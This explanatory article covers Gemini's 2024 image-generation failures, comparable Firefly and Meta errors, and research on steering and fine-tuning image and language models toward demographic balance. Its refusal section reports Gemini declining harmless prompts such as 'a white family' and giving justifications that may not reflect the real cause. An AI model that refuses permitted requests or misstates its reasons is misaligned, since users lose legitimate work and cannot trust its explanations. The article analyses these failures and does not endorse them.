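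Google paused pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew, without allowing for prompts that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but did not guarantee that it would produce no more embarrassing pictures. Sourojit Ghosh, who studies bias in image generators at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that avoiding such pictures should be a fairly low bar for a company with Google's data.

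### The six months before people returned

On 26 February Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said at a conference that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly", as Quartz reported. He expected the paused image tool to return in a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). The next day chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

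The wait lasted six months instead of a few weeks. On 28 August 2024 Google said it would restore pictures of people over the coming days, using a new image model, Imagen 3. At first, only subscribers to the paid Advanced, Business and Enterprise versions got access, and only in English. Google's *New in Gemini* describes this as an early access version that excludes photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google later began extending the feature to free users, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

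The announcement mentioned technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, but it gave no error rates, so readers couldn't tell how often the new version got historical prompts right. The ban on identifiable individuals may also have excluded some of the hardest prompts. For example, a generator that blocks photorealistic images of George Washington has no chance to show him as the wrong race.

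### How a rule to show a range produced Black founders

Raghavan didn't say in his explanation what the "tuning" was. It could have been new training for the image model, written instructions to the chatbot, or both. Reporting at the time pointed to prompt rewriting. *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, says that Gemini rewrote prompts to add diversity, as DALL·E 3 did. It also advertises an interview in which Hassabis discusses why.

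The only detailed description comes from unnamed Google employees. Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, written for the online outlet Pirate Wires, gives these steps:

1. Gemini recognises that the user wants a picture and passes the request to a smaller language model.
2. The smaller model rewrites the request to add diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" becomes several descriptions, including an Asian mechanic laughing, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.
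3. The image model checks the new descriptions against safety rules on matters such as self-harm, children and real people, then draws the pictures.
4. A second safety check looks at the finished pictures before the user sees them.

In this account, Google had trained the smaller model with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds a small set of new weights to an existing model. The training examples came from a third language model that followed pages of diversity instructions. One employee said the team spent "probably half" of its engineering hours on this work. Google has not confirmed any of these details, and the article is hostile to the company and attacks its diversity policies throughout. The general outline is believable because OpenAI had already shipped something similar.

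If the account is right, it would help explain why the rule had no exception for history. A developer can add a line about historical figures to written instructions in minutes, but a model that has learned to rewrite prompts from examples needs new examples to learn an exception. If nearly all the original examples add a mix of ethnicities to a bare prompt, the model would probably treat "the Founding Fathers" the same way as "an auto mechanic".

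An invented example shows how badly a rule without exceptions does when a prompt has one right answer. Suppose a user asks for a picture of four of the founders, and the rule picks each man's ethnicity independently, with equal chances for seven groups, one of them white. The chance that all four are white is:

1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/2,401

The rule therefore produces an accurate picture about once in 2,400 attempts. If it also picks each person's sex with equal probability, four white men appear once in 38,416 attempts. Even with a more realistic mix of groups, in which each person has a 60% chance of being white, all four would be white in only 13% of pictures. A rewriter instructed to vary the people within each picture, like DALL·E 3's, would do worse because its instructions steer it away from showing four white men.

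The same arithmetic applies to the charge that Gemini was erasing white people. In the seven-group example, 54% of the pictures contain no white founder even though the rule favours no group, so a single picture without white people is weak evidence of hostility to them. Five in a row would be stronger evidence, because an even-handed rule would produce that run less than 5% of the time. The viral posts can't show whether the charge is true, because they aren't a random sample. Solana's mechanic example can't either. None of the three mechanics it describes is white, but the list ends in "etc.", so it may leave others out.

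### How caution became refusal

Over-refusal happens when a system mistakes a harmless request for a sensitive one and declines it. Raghavan gave "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" as examples of requests that Gemini should have drawn as asked. Reporters and users found that it often wouldn't draw white people at all. The table combines tests from Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* with posts by X users that the outlet collected.

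| Request | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| A white person | Refusal | Fox |
| A Black person | Refusal, with an offer of pictures celebrating Black people's achievements | Fox |
| Pictures celebrating white people's achievements | Refusal | Fox |
| The same for Native Americans or Asians | Pictures | Fox |
| A white family | Refusal | An X user |
| A Black family | A picture | The same X user |
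| A white, "Caucasian" or "European" scientist | Refusal | Another X user |
| A Black or Hispanic scientist | Pictures of women | The same X user |

Some of these requests may not have tested the image generator. When Fox accepted the offer in the second row, it received pictures of Maya Angelou, Thurgood Marshall, Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey. Google had tuned the generator to avoid depicting real people, so these were probably existing photographs. In that case, the chat model refused before any request for a new picture reached the rewriter or the image model.

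Google didn't say how Gemini became more cautious. Over-refusal often begins with safety training, in which developers reward a chat model for declining harmful requests. Many harmful requests mention race, so the model can learn to treat any mention of race as a warning sign and decline "a white family" along with racist requests. Google has not confirmed that this happened to Gemini, and it doesn't by itself explain why Gemini drew the Black family. Either a deliberate instruction or training examples that marked requests about white people as more suspect would explain the difference.

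The reasons Gemini gave in its replies don't help to choose between those two. When it refused to draw a white family, it cited guidelines against content that specifies ethnicity, but such guidelines would have ruled out the Black family too. A language model can write a plausible justification for a refusal even when the refusal had a different cause.

### Why two faults looked like one policy

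A user who asked for the American Founding Fathers might get Black and Asian ones. Users can usually get around an unwanted prompt rewrite by stating the missing detail, but a user who asked for white men might get a short lecture on stereotypes instead of a picture. A user who saw both results could reasonably conclude that Google had forbidden images of white people.

The press also sometimes treated the faults as one. Platformer attributed the refusals to prompt rewriting, while Raghavan described them as a separate problem. But Platformer thought Google's early statements pointed to "a bug rather than a policy choice", and Raghavan later wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

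The diversity rule and the refusals needed separate fixes. Gemini would still have declined to draw a white family if Google had removed only the diversity rule, and relaxing only the refusals would not have stopped it from answering a plain request for the Founding Fathers with a racially mixed group.

### Adobe's Firefly

In March 2024 the news site Semafor tried similar prompts on Firefly, Adobe's image generator. Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, reports that Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. Even when the prompt specified a comic book character who was an old white man, only one of Firefly's four pictures matched. The other three showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman.

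Adobe had trained Firefly on stock images, openly licensed work and public domain material. This avoided the indiscriminate web collection that many people had blamed for image generators' biases. Careful licensing didn't prevent this error, though, because it doesn't affect whether a later step adds ethnicities to a prompt that needs none.

Adobe replied that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". It said that it trained on diverse datasets to avoid harmful stereotypes, that the pictures were "inadvertently off base", and that it could fix such problems by retraining or by adjusting filters. Firefly's intended use is a partial defense of the pictures of the soldiers and the convention, but not of the comic book character, who was neither historical nor photorealistic and whose race and sex the prompt had stated.

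Albergotti found that customers had complained to Adobe about that fault as early as May 2023, about nine months before Google launched Gemini's image feature, but the complaints attracted little attention. One user was drawing a comic with an elderly white man in it and kept getting one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian and one white character. Semafor did not report how many times it ran each prompt, so its test shows that Firefly made these errors but not how often.

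### Meta's Imagine

Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) describes tests of Imagine, the image generator Meta had built into Instagram and Facebook messages. Many of its pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group. The prompt "a group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced only women in football uniforms.

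The last two results replace one narrow depiction with another instead of showing a range of people. If a diversity step caused them, it changed who the model shows by default without adding variety. Meta had trained the underlying model, Emu, on public Facebook and Instagram pictures, a third kind of training data, and the mistakes were similar.

Meta's Imagine also produced historically inaccurate pictures and refused some prompts. It gave no picture for "pope" but drew Black popes when Axios asked for a group of popes. In Instagram, it blocked several words, including "Nazi" and "slave". This word filter is cruder than Gemini's refusals, and it can hide historical inaccuracies by blocking prompts that might reveal them. Meta did not immediately comment. Axios, like Semafor, gave examples but did not report how often the problems occurred.

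### The case for hasty testing

Google cofounder Sergey Brin said at a San Francisco event that the company had "definitely messed up" and that the image errors were "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*). Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work. Based on his experience at OpenAI, he guessed that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available.

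The nature of the errors supports them, because anyone could have found the fault by asking for a picture of a pope or a Founding Father. Google also knew that image generators could treat groups unfairly. According to the Associated Press, it had declined to release the original Imagen in 2022 partly because of concerns about bias. A team that tests only for too little diversity, as OpenAI did in its published evaluation of DALL·E 2, won't find this kind of fault. OpenAI later tested its image generator for ahistorical pictures too.

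Solana's sources say someone warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch, though this is unconfirmed. If they are right, Google had found the fault and released the product anyway, and more testing would not have helped unless someone acted on the results. Whether or not they are right, poor testing can explain only how the fault reached the public, not why Google wrote the rule as it did.

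Brin also said that Gemini should be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. He didn't say what the 80% measured. Gemini still couldn't generate pictures of people for the public at the time, so the figure may refer to its text replies.

### The case for politics

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, first accused Google of timidity, then blamed its culture as Gemini's text replies drew attention. Albergotti summarized this view as the belief that the mishaps reflected a far-left outlook that Google had built into its technology. The view persisted, and a 2025 US executive order cited the episode.

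In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) collected supporting accounts from former employees. A former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI groups, said that "the model is just a reflection of the people who trained it". Others said engineers had to state the diversity impact of even tiny software fixes. Block and Reingold add that 88% of Google employees' political donations in 2020 went to Democrats.

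Much of this concerns Google rather than Gemini. Shaun Maguire, the most prominent witness, left Google's investment arm in 2019, before Gemini existed, and the investment arm called his claims about hiring "baseless and factually inaccurate". The donations show what employees believed, but a rule to vary the people in pictures also has an ordinary commercial purpose. As Platformer points out, a chatbot with users around the world rarely knows who is asking, so showing several kinds of people makes it more likely that one picture will suit the user.

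Gemini's reported refusals were lopsided, which is harder to dismiss because a purely accidental fault would more likely have affected every group alike. The complaints about its text answers are also harder to dismiss, since no image prompt was being rewritten there. Gemini replied that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Brin conceded that Google didn't know why the model "leans left in many cases", though he said this was unintended and that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would also produce far-left answers if tested deeply enough. The Stalin answer could equally come from training a chatbot to avoid taking sides.

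Politics and poor testing can both be part of the explanation. If nearly everyone on a team worries about the same kind of unfairness, the team may not think to test for the opposite kind, even if no one wants the result.

### The case for a fault any developer could commit

Albergotti argues that the episode exposed a technical shortcoming. Developers want variety in some pictures and historical accuracy in others, and the language models of the time had difficulty distinguishing the two cases. His main evidence is the Firefly results, since Adobe has a more traditional corporate structure and, in his description, was never a centre of employee activism. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, took a similar view of Google's intentions. In Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*, he calls the diversity rule "not unreasonable" for a global audience and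 thinks Google probably didn't foresee its effect on historical figures.

The companies had also faced the same pressure. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* describes how public criticism of skewed images led developers to add diversity measures. The quickest response is a general instruction to vary the people shown, and any developer that adopts one without exceptions will get images of Black Founding Fathers, whatever its staff believe.

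Albergotti goes too far, though, in calling the shortcoming inherent in the architecture of generative AI. Someone had to add the step that widened the range, and Peinl's later tests suggest that a capable language model can often recognise a historical prompt. The comparison between companies is also limited, because Google, Adobe and Meta are all large California technology firms. The Firefly and Meta results therefore don't rule out the politics of the whole industry as the cause.

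The historical prompts that Semafor and Axios reported were all for roles held mostly by white people. Prompts for roles held mostly by other groups would separate the explanations better. A rule without exceptions should make the same mistake with these prompts and put white people among Zulu warriors or the samurai of feudal Japan. If a generator diversified the American founders but not the Zulu warriors, its developers must have written a more selective rule, or the model must have learned one.

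## Steering and fine-tuning the image model toward a set mix of people

Besides rewriting prompts, developers can intervene in the image model itself. Steering adjusts the model's calculations while it generates an image, and fine-tuning trains it further, changing its weights. Both require access to the model's internals, so the published tests mostly use open models such as Stable Diffusion.

### From noise to a picture

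A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having the model predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a new picture, the system starts with pure noise. In each of a few dozen rounds, the model predicts the remaining noise and the system subtracts a small part of that prediction.

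A network called a text encoder turns the prompt's words into lists of numbers. Cross-attention layers in the image model connect those lists to places in the picture, so the word "doctor" can affect the area where a face is forming. Guidance then strengthens the prompt's influence by exaggerating the difference between the model's predictions with the prompt and with a blank prompt.

### Fair Diffusion's extra push

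Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, introduced a form of steering that many later papers use as a point of comparison. They add a third term to the guidance formula:

guided prediction = blank prediction + *w* × (prompted prediction − blank prediction) + fair guidance

The new term comes from short texts that are separate from the user's prompt. In simplified form, the push toward drawing a woman is:

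fair guidance = *s* × (prediction for "female person" − prediction for "male person")

The number *s* sets the strength of the push, and swapping the two texts pushes toward a man instead. For each picture, the method works like this:

1. A lookup table recognises a listed word in the prompt, such as "firefighter", and supplies the two texts.
2. A random draw picks "female" or "male", each with a 50% chance.
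3. In every round of noise removal, the system adds the push in the chosen direction.

Friedrich and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with about 150 occupations, making 250 pictures of each with steering and 250 without. They aimed for equal numbers of men and women and accepted anything from 46% to 54% women. The median occupation fell outside that band without steering and inside it with steering, both among jobs that lean male in the training data and among those that lean female. Individual occupations still varied, partly by chance. Even if every picture had an equal chance of showing a man or a woman, nearly one occupation in five would fall outside the band with only 250 pictures each.

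The steered pictures also kept most of their original composition. In one comparison, adding "female" to a firefighter prompt produced an entirely different picture, while steering mainly changed the person's apparent sex.

### Why a random draw alters a pope as readily as a chief executive

The random choice between "female" and "male" ignores the rest of the prompt. Friedrich and colleagues also applied it regardless of what the model would otherwise have produced, so a picture that would have shown a woman can become one of a man. The table shows the effect with invented starting figures, assuming that the push always succeeds.

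| Prompt | Women before steering | Women after steering | Smallest share of pictures that had to change | Share that does change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| A job already drawn evenly | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| A pope | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Choosing each person's gender at random, with equal odds, changes the gender shown in half the pictures, whatever the prompt. Most of those changes help to reach the target in pictures of chief executives, but in pictures of popes they are all errors, because every pope has been a man.

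The lookup table offers some protection, because a prompt without a listed word gets no push. But a table that lists "doctor" would also match "a female doctor", and a developer who extends it to every kind of person will include popes. The prompt also still pulls the image toward a man, so a weak push may fail to change a pope. Friedrich and colleagues used fairly low strengths to avoid altering pictures too much. They didn't measure the effect on prompts for a pope or on any others that fix a person's sex.

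The paper describes the method's independence from the prompt as an advantage, because the software doesn't have to work out where in a sentence to insert "female". Users are meant to fill in the table and choose the proportions themselves, such as 70 to 30 instead of 50 to 50. They can then switch off a rule they wrote when they want a picture of a pope, but if a company builds the same rule into its product, users may not know it exists.

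### Fine-tuning with an alignment loss

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, instead trained the model to produce a chosen mix of people by itself. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from what the developer wants. A skew appears only across many pictures, so their "distributional alignment loss" scores pictures in batches.

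The model generates a batch of pictures for one prompt, and an attribute classifier estimates the probability that each shows a woman. The software then draws one label per picture at random from the target distribution, here "female" or "male" with equal chances. It matches labels to pictures to minimize the total change, a procedure called optimal transport. With two groups, the pictures that already look most female get the "female" labels. The software works out how often each picture would get each label over all possible draws, then gives the picture its more frequent label as a target. If that label's frequency is below a threshold, 80% in the gender experiment, the picture gets no target.

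Here is how this would work for an invented batch of six doctors. (The real batches for gender had 24 pictures.)

| Classifier's probability that the picture shows a woman | How often the picture gets the label "female" | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | Keep it a woman |
| 0.40 | 89% | Make it a woman |
| 0.15 | 66% | No target |
| 0.10 | 34% | No target |
| 0.05 | 11% | Keep it a man |
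| 0.02 | 2% | Keep it a man |

The person's sex has to change in only one of the six pictures, the one nearest the classifier's boundary. Fair Diffusion's random draw would change three of the six on average. For each picture with a target, the alignment loss is −log(the classifier's probability for the target group), which is large when that probability is low and near zero when it is close to 1.

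A model could satisfy this loss by drawing nothing but perfectly balanced faces and ignoring the rest of the prompt. Two more terms discourage that:

total loss = alignment loss + *a* × difference from the original picture + *b* × distance from the nearest real face

The middle term compares each new picture with one that a frozen copy of the original model generates from the same prompt and starting noise. CLIP and DINO, two networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers, measure how similar the two pictures are. In the gender experiment, the weight *a* was 8 for a picture that already matched its target. For a picture that had to change, it was 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face. The loss therefore penalises changes to a face 25 times less when the person is supposed to change.

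The loss depends on the finished picture, so training has to trace each error back through every round of noise removal. The exact calculation becomes unstable, and Shen and colleagues got training to work by treating the rounds as separate. They trained only a small set of weights (LoRA) added to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 occupations, and tested the result on 50 others.

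### What fine-tuning achieved

The main measure is the gap between groups' shares of the pictures, averaged over all pairs of groups. A gender gap of 0.67 means the majority sex makes up about 84% of an occupation's pictures on average, and a gap of 0.16 means 58%. The last column treats each combination of sex and race as a separate group.

| Trained to even out | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap for sex and race combined |
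|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

These reductions are large, and the average match between image and prompt, measured by CLIP score, barely changed. The target can also be an uneven split. When Shen and colleagues aimed for 25% older people while also balancing gender and race, 24.8% of the people in the images were older.

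Classifiers had trouble telling some of the original categories apart, so Shen and colleagues used four racial groups: Asian, Black, Indian, and one that combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. A model that never drew a Latino or Middle Eastern person could therefore still get a perfect score on race.

Their comparison with DebiasVL, an older method that removes gender-related directions from the prompt's encoding, shows how fragile such interventions can be. With one prompt template, DebiasVL reduced the gender gap from 0.61 to 0.38. With a longer template and the same training occupations, it raised the gap from 0.67 to 0.98, so the images for nearly every occupation showed only one sex.

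### The prompts the two founding papers left out

Neither Fair Diffusion nor the fine-tuning paper reports how often its method changes a person's race or sex when the prompt specifies it. Fair Diffusion measured results for prompts that name only an occupation. It also shows a few pictures for "A photo of a woman" steered toward different ethnicities, but that prompt doesn't specify ethnicity, and the paper gives no counts for it.

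Shen and colleagues informally tested 19 prompts that real users had written. They made six pictures of each with the original and the fine-tuned model and compared them by eye. Many of the prompts had nothing to do with a person's race or sex, such as a squirrel in the style of the *Mona Lisa*. The actress Elizabeth Olsen remained recognisable, but the fine-tuned model seemed worse at depicting the rapper Snoop Dogg. A prompt for a painting of a woman still produced only women across 36 pictures. Shen and colleagues say these observations are the lead author's subjective judgement and may not generalise.

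The painting is the most relevant result because it suggests that the model hadn't only learned to alternate between men and women. But the word "woman" explicitly specifies the person's sex, so this is one of the easiest fixed prompts to respect. The check didn't include popes, kings or Founding Fathers, and it gave no count for prompts like "a white veterinarian".

### How a change spreads

#### Through shared weights

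Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so training on occupations can affect any other prompt too, whereas a lookup table affects only the prompts that match it. Developers want some of this wider effect because they can't train on every possible job, and Shen and colleagues rely on it carrying over to new ones.

It also carried over to prompts worded quite differently from the training examples. For the prompt "English writer and essayist", the gender gap fell from 0.86 to 0.37 and the race gap from 0.50 to 0.38. In the painting of a woman, the share of Asian women rose, though Shen and colleagues had not trained the model on the word "woman".

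Shen and colleagues also tested 40 prompts taken from web captions, including "Vintage photo of rancher". They scored all 40 on how evenly the groups appeared, as if each prompt left open who to show. By this measure, as in OpenAI's evaluation of DALL·E 2, a more even mix of popes would have been an improvement.

Training can also change attributes that nobody meant to change. Training for race alone raised the gender gap from 0.67 to 0.74, though that rise is small compared with the differences between occupations and may not mean much. Training for gender and race together reduced the share of older people from 20.2% to 14.7%. Adding a target for age corrected this, but developers can only add targets for side effects they know about.

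#### Through clothes, houses and backgrounds

Image models learn from pictures in which people's appearance is correlated with clothes, places and wealth. Steering a model toward one of these can change the others too, which researchers call attribute entanglement. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows examples for the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Two earlier methods reduced one racial stereotype by generating more Black and Indian men. But they also changed the materials and style of the houses and made some look poor or run-down, which introduced another stereotype.

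Entanglement-Free Attention adds a small module for each group to the cross-attention layers. During training, masks mark where the person is in the picture, and a penalty discourages the module from acting elsewhere. Once trained, the system doesn't need the masks.

The way Park and colleagues train their modules could worsen the problem for prompts that specify a person's demographic group. To train the module for women, they take a noisy picture of a woman, pair it with a prompt that names a different group, and train the module to recover the woman. The mismatched prompt stands in for a word like "doctor", which implies a man without saying so, but using it trains the module to override a sex that the prompt states outright. When the model generates an image, one of the modules is chosen at random, with equal chances. Unless something checks the prompt first, a request for "a male doctor"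 seems likely to produce a woman in many cases.

#### Through the classifier

Fine-tuning trains the image model to produce pictures that the attribute classifier labels as intended, so the model can learn the classifier's mistakes. Shen and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned the U-Net, the part of the model that predicts the noise. The classifier gave some pictures the intended label, but they looked to the lead author like the other sex. Skin texture also got worse in some of them.

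Shen and colleagues used a separately trained classifier for the evaluation, but the scores still didn't show the problem with tuning the U-Net. This left a gender gap of 0.22, against 0.23 for tuning the text encoder. The U-Net version also scored better on similarity to the original pictures, perhaps because it had changed small details that influence a classifier instead of the person's appearance. They recommend tuning the text encoder or a learned addition to the prompt instead.

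A classifier trained on faces also can't detect whether a group's presence makes sense in the picture. It labels a woman in a papal robe the same as a woman in a suit.

### Newer methods and their figures

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid retraining the main model. One of them, RespoDiff (Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues, 2025), learns an adjustment for each group and adds it at the model's bottleneck, the middle layers where its representation of the picture is most compressed. One part of the adjustment makes the prediction for "a person" resemble the prediction for a group, such as "a woman", and the other keeps that prediction close to the model's original one. Like Fair Diffusion, RespoDiff picks the group for each picture at random.

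*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoded prompt before the model starts drawing. It uses a small set of prompts, such as "a lady playing computer", to find the directions along which the encodings of different groups differ. It then removes most of the information about group from each new prompt's encoding. This can produce a bland, in-between face, so the method adds some random variation back along the same directions.

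The table gives the results each team reports for its own method. RespoDiff's figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FairImagen's are for Stable Diffusion 3, and the teams use different scales, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

| Method and attribute | Balance between groups | Fit to the prompt (higher is better) | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| RespoDiff, gender | 0.68 → 0.14 (lower is better) | 27.51 → 27.30 | 14.09 → 14.91 (lower is better) |
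| RespoDiff, race | 0.56 → 0.16 (lower is better) | 27.51 → 27.53 | 14.09 → 12.82 (lower is better) |
| FairImagen, gender | 0.167 → 0.560 (higher is better) | 0.785 → 0.771 | 0.574 → 0.541 (higher is better) |
| FairImagen, race | 0.193 → 0.389 (higher is better) | 0.785 → 0.760 | 0.574 → 0.536 (higher is better) |

FairImagen's gender result corresponds to a fall in the majority sex's share from about 92% to 72%, a large improvement but still far from even. RespoDiff's results held up fairly well on the larger model SDXL, where the gender score fell from 0.72 to 0.26.

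Sreelatha and colleagues also tested the fine-tuning method of Shen and colleagues and got much worse results than its inventors had. The gender score fell only to 0.40, and the fit to the prompt dropped from 27.51 to 23.90, whereas Shen and colleagues had found almost no loss of fit. The teams used different prompts and measures, and Sreelatha and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so it's hard to say how much loss a developer should expect.

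Balance and fidelity do trade off within RespoDiff. Switching off the part that preserves the original prediction improved the gender score slightly, to 0.12, but lowered the fit to 26.12. Giving that part eight times its usual weight raised the fit to 27.53 but worsened the gender score to 0.29.

The small average losses in the table are a poor measure of overcorrection, because an average can hide large drops on a few captions. Sreelatha and colleagues also measured how well images fit 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, and gender steering reduced the score from 31.33 to 30.67. If the score dropped by 10 points on 3% of the captions and stayed the same on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.3. They acknowledge that the method may produce "contextually inappropriate outputs" outside the professions they studied, but they don't report how often this happens.

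Other recent methods have been tested more narrowly. Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, demonstrate theirs on prompts for nurses, firefighters and chief executives, which all leave open what kind of person to show. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, found that earlier steering methods often damaged image quality and fit to the prompt, so they adjust the prompt's encoding during generation. *FairGen* (2025) describes a method that can aim for any mix of people the user chooses in advance.

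### Methods that try to leave fixed prompts alone

Fu and colleagues tested historical roles with the prompts "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". They compared FairImagen with several alternatives, including FairPrompt, which adds words for each group in equal numbers. FairPrompt produced some images of women for these prompts, while FairImagen still produced mostly images of men.

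This is encouraging, but three prompts can't establish an error rate, and the test covered only sex, so an image of a Black or Asian king of medieval France would have passed. The blacksmith is also a less clear-cut case than the other two, because the law of succession barred women from the French throne, but nothing similar kept all women from working as blacksmiths.

FairImagen may also have passed partly because it is a weaker intervention. On ordinary occupations, its gender score was 0.560, compared with 0.732 for FairPrompt. A method that often fails to change a firefighter will often fail to change a pope too. Comparing the two methods at settings that produce equally balanced images of firefighters would show whether FairImagen treats popes differently. Fu and colleagues themselves warn that FairImagen may distort prompts strongly tied to a culture or historical period.

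EquiSteer, which Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, introduced in July 2026, checks the prompt before it intervenes. They started from simple steering of the cross-attention layers:

new activation = old activation + *α* × steering vector for the chosen group

An activation is the list of numbers a layer outputs, and the steering vector is the typical difference between activations for prompts with and without the group's name. Gaintseva and colleagues found that no single steering strength *α* worked, because low values couldn't overcome the model's defaults and high values could override a sex the user had stated.

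Gaintseva and colleagues therefore added a check that turns steering off when the prompt seems to specify a group. In the first round of noise removal, it measures how strongly the activations at one layer point toward each group. Each group's threshold is halfway between the average for neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", and the average for specific ones, such as "a photo of a male doctor". If the signal for any group is above its threshold, the model generates the image without steering. Otherwise, the system removes any existing signal for the attribute and adds the vector for a randomly chosen group. They report that this reduced the average gap between groups by up to 87% across four image models, and that prompts naming a group still produced images of that group.

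The gate improves on a draw that ignores the prompt, and it suits prompts like "a male nurse". Historical roles such as pope are harder, because the gate measures only how strongly the text evokes a man, and "a chief executive" evokes one too. The gate will treat both correctly only if the model's association is strong enough for popes and weak enough for chief executives. In the published examples, chief executives fall below the threshold and do change. A job with an even stronger male stereotype might exceed it, and the gate would then preserve a bias it was supposed to let the intervention correct. If the model only weakly associates a historical group's name with the group's sex or race, the gate would let the intervention change that trait when it should be preserved.

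FairImagen has a similar limit, since Fu and colleagues attribute its result for the blacksmith to the gender association in the original encoding. Both methods use the strength of a learned association to judge whether a prompt determines who should appear. Strong associations often do accompany such prompts, but training data can contain a strong stereotype about a role anyone could fill and very little about a role limited to certain people.

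### What it costs to undo a mistake

Suppose a developer discovers after release that the product draws female popes. If written instructions to a prompt rewriter caused this, the developer can quickly add an exception without changing pictures whose prompts the rewriter leaves alone. Fair Diffusion is similarly easy to correct, because the developer can edit the lookup table or set the steering strength to zero for certain prompts.

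Removing a fine-tuned change can also be quick. Shen and colleagues trained a separate set of LoRA weights, so a developer who kept the original model can stop using them. This brings back the male popes, but it also brings back the original skew for doctors and firefighters.

Correcting only the popes takes more work. The developer has to collect prompts that the model should leave alone, add them to the training set and train again. The loss that Shen and colleagues designed already drops the alignment term for pictures without a face and only penalises differences from the original, and a developer could extend this to popes. Each of their gender or race training runs took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors, for a model that is small by current standards. The developer would then have to retest prompts of every kind, because the effects of the new training can spread to other prompts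 in the same ways as those of the old.

In their survey, Smith and colleagues call prompt changes a "superficial patch" because the image model's own associations remain. This is a fair criticism of prompt changes as a cure for bias, but leaving the model unchanged also makes them easy to reverse. A rule written as text is easier to remove than one trained into a model's weights, as the rule in Gemini's rewriter reportedly was.

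A developer can get some of the benefits of both steering and fine-tuning by keeping the fine-tuned weights separate and loading them only for prompts that don't specify what the person should look like. If the system then depicted popes incorrectly, the error would be in the software that sorts the prompts, which is easier to correct. This works only for a service the developer runs. Once people have downloaded a fine-tuned model, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone replace the old one.

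## The same error in language models that learn to treat all groups alike

A language model can also apply a general fairness rule where it doesn't belong. US law makes men but not women subject to a military draft, so a model that answers as if the sexes were interchangeable gets the law wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, treat Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis as one symptom of this wider problem. They argue that researchers often count any distinction between groups as unfair, even when the law, the facts or the question requires one.

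A review of 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group membership. A developer who relied on those 32 benchmarks would get no warning if a model also started to ignore differences that matter.

In January 2025, Wang and colleagues asked public chatbots two questions, adding a request not to rely on stereotypes. Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China, and Claude wrongly answered that the US military's basic fitness tests set the same standards for men and women. Single conversations can't show that the added request caused these answers, but Wang and colleagues had already run a larger test that provides stronger evidence.

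### Facts, values and associations

Wang and colleagues sort fairness questions into three kinds. A descriptive question has a factual answer, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. A normative question depends on values, such as whether employers should recruit more people from a group. A correlation question, such as how to complete "The woman worked as", measures associations without settling whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. They left out correlation questions because these have no clear right answer, and wrote four benchmarks for each of the other two kinds.

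| Benchmark | Kind | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries has the larger share of a religious group |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is overrepresented in a US job |
| Law | Descriptive | When US law permits or requires different treatment |
| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group has the better claim to US asylum |
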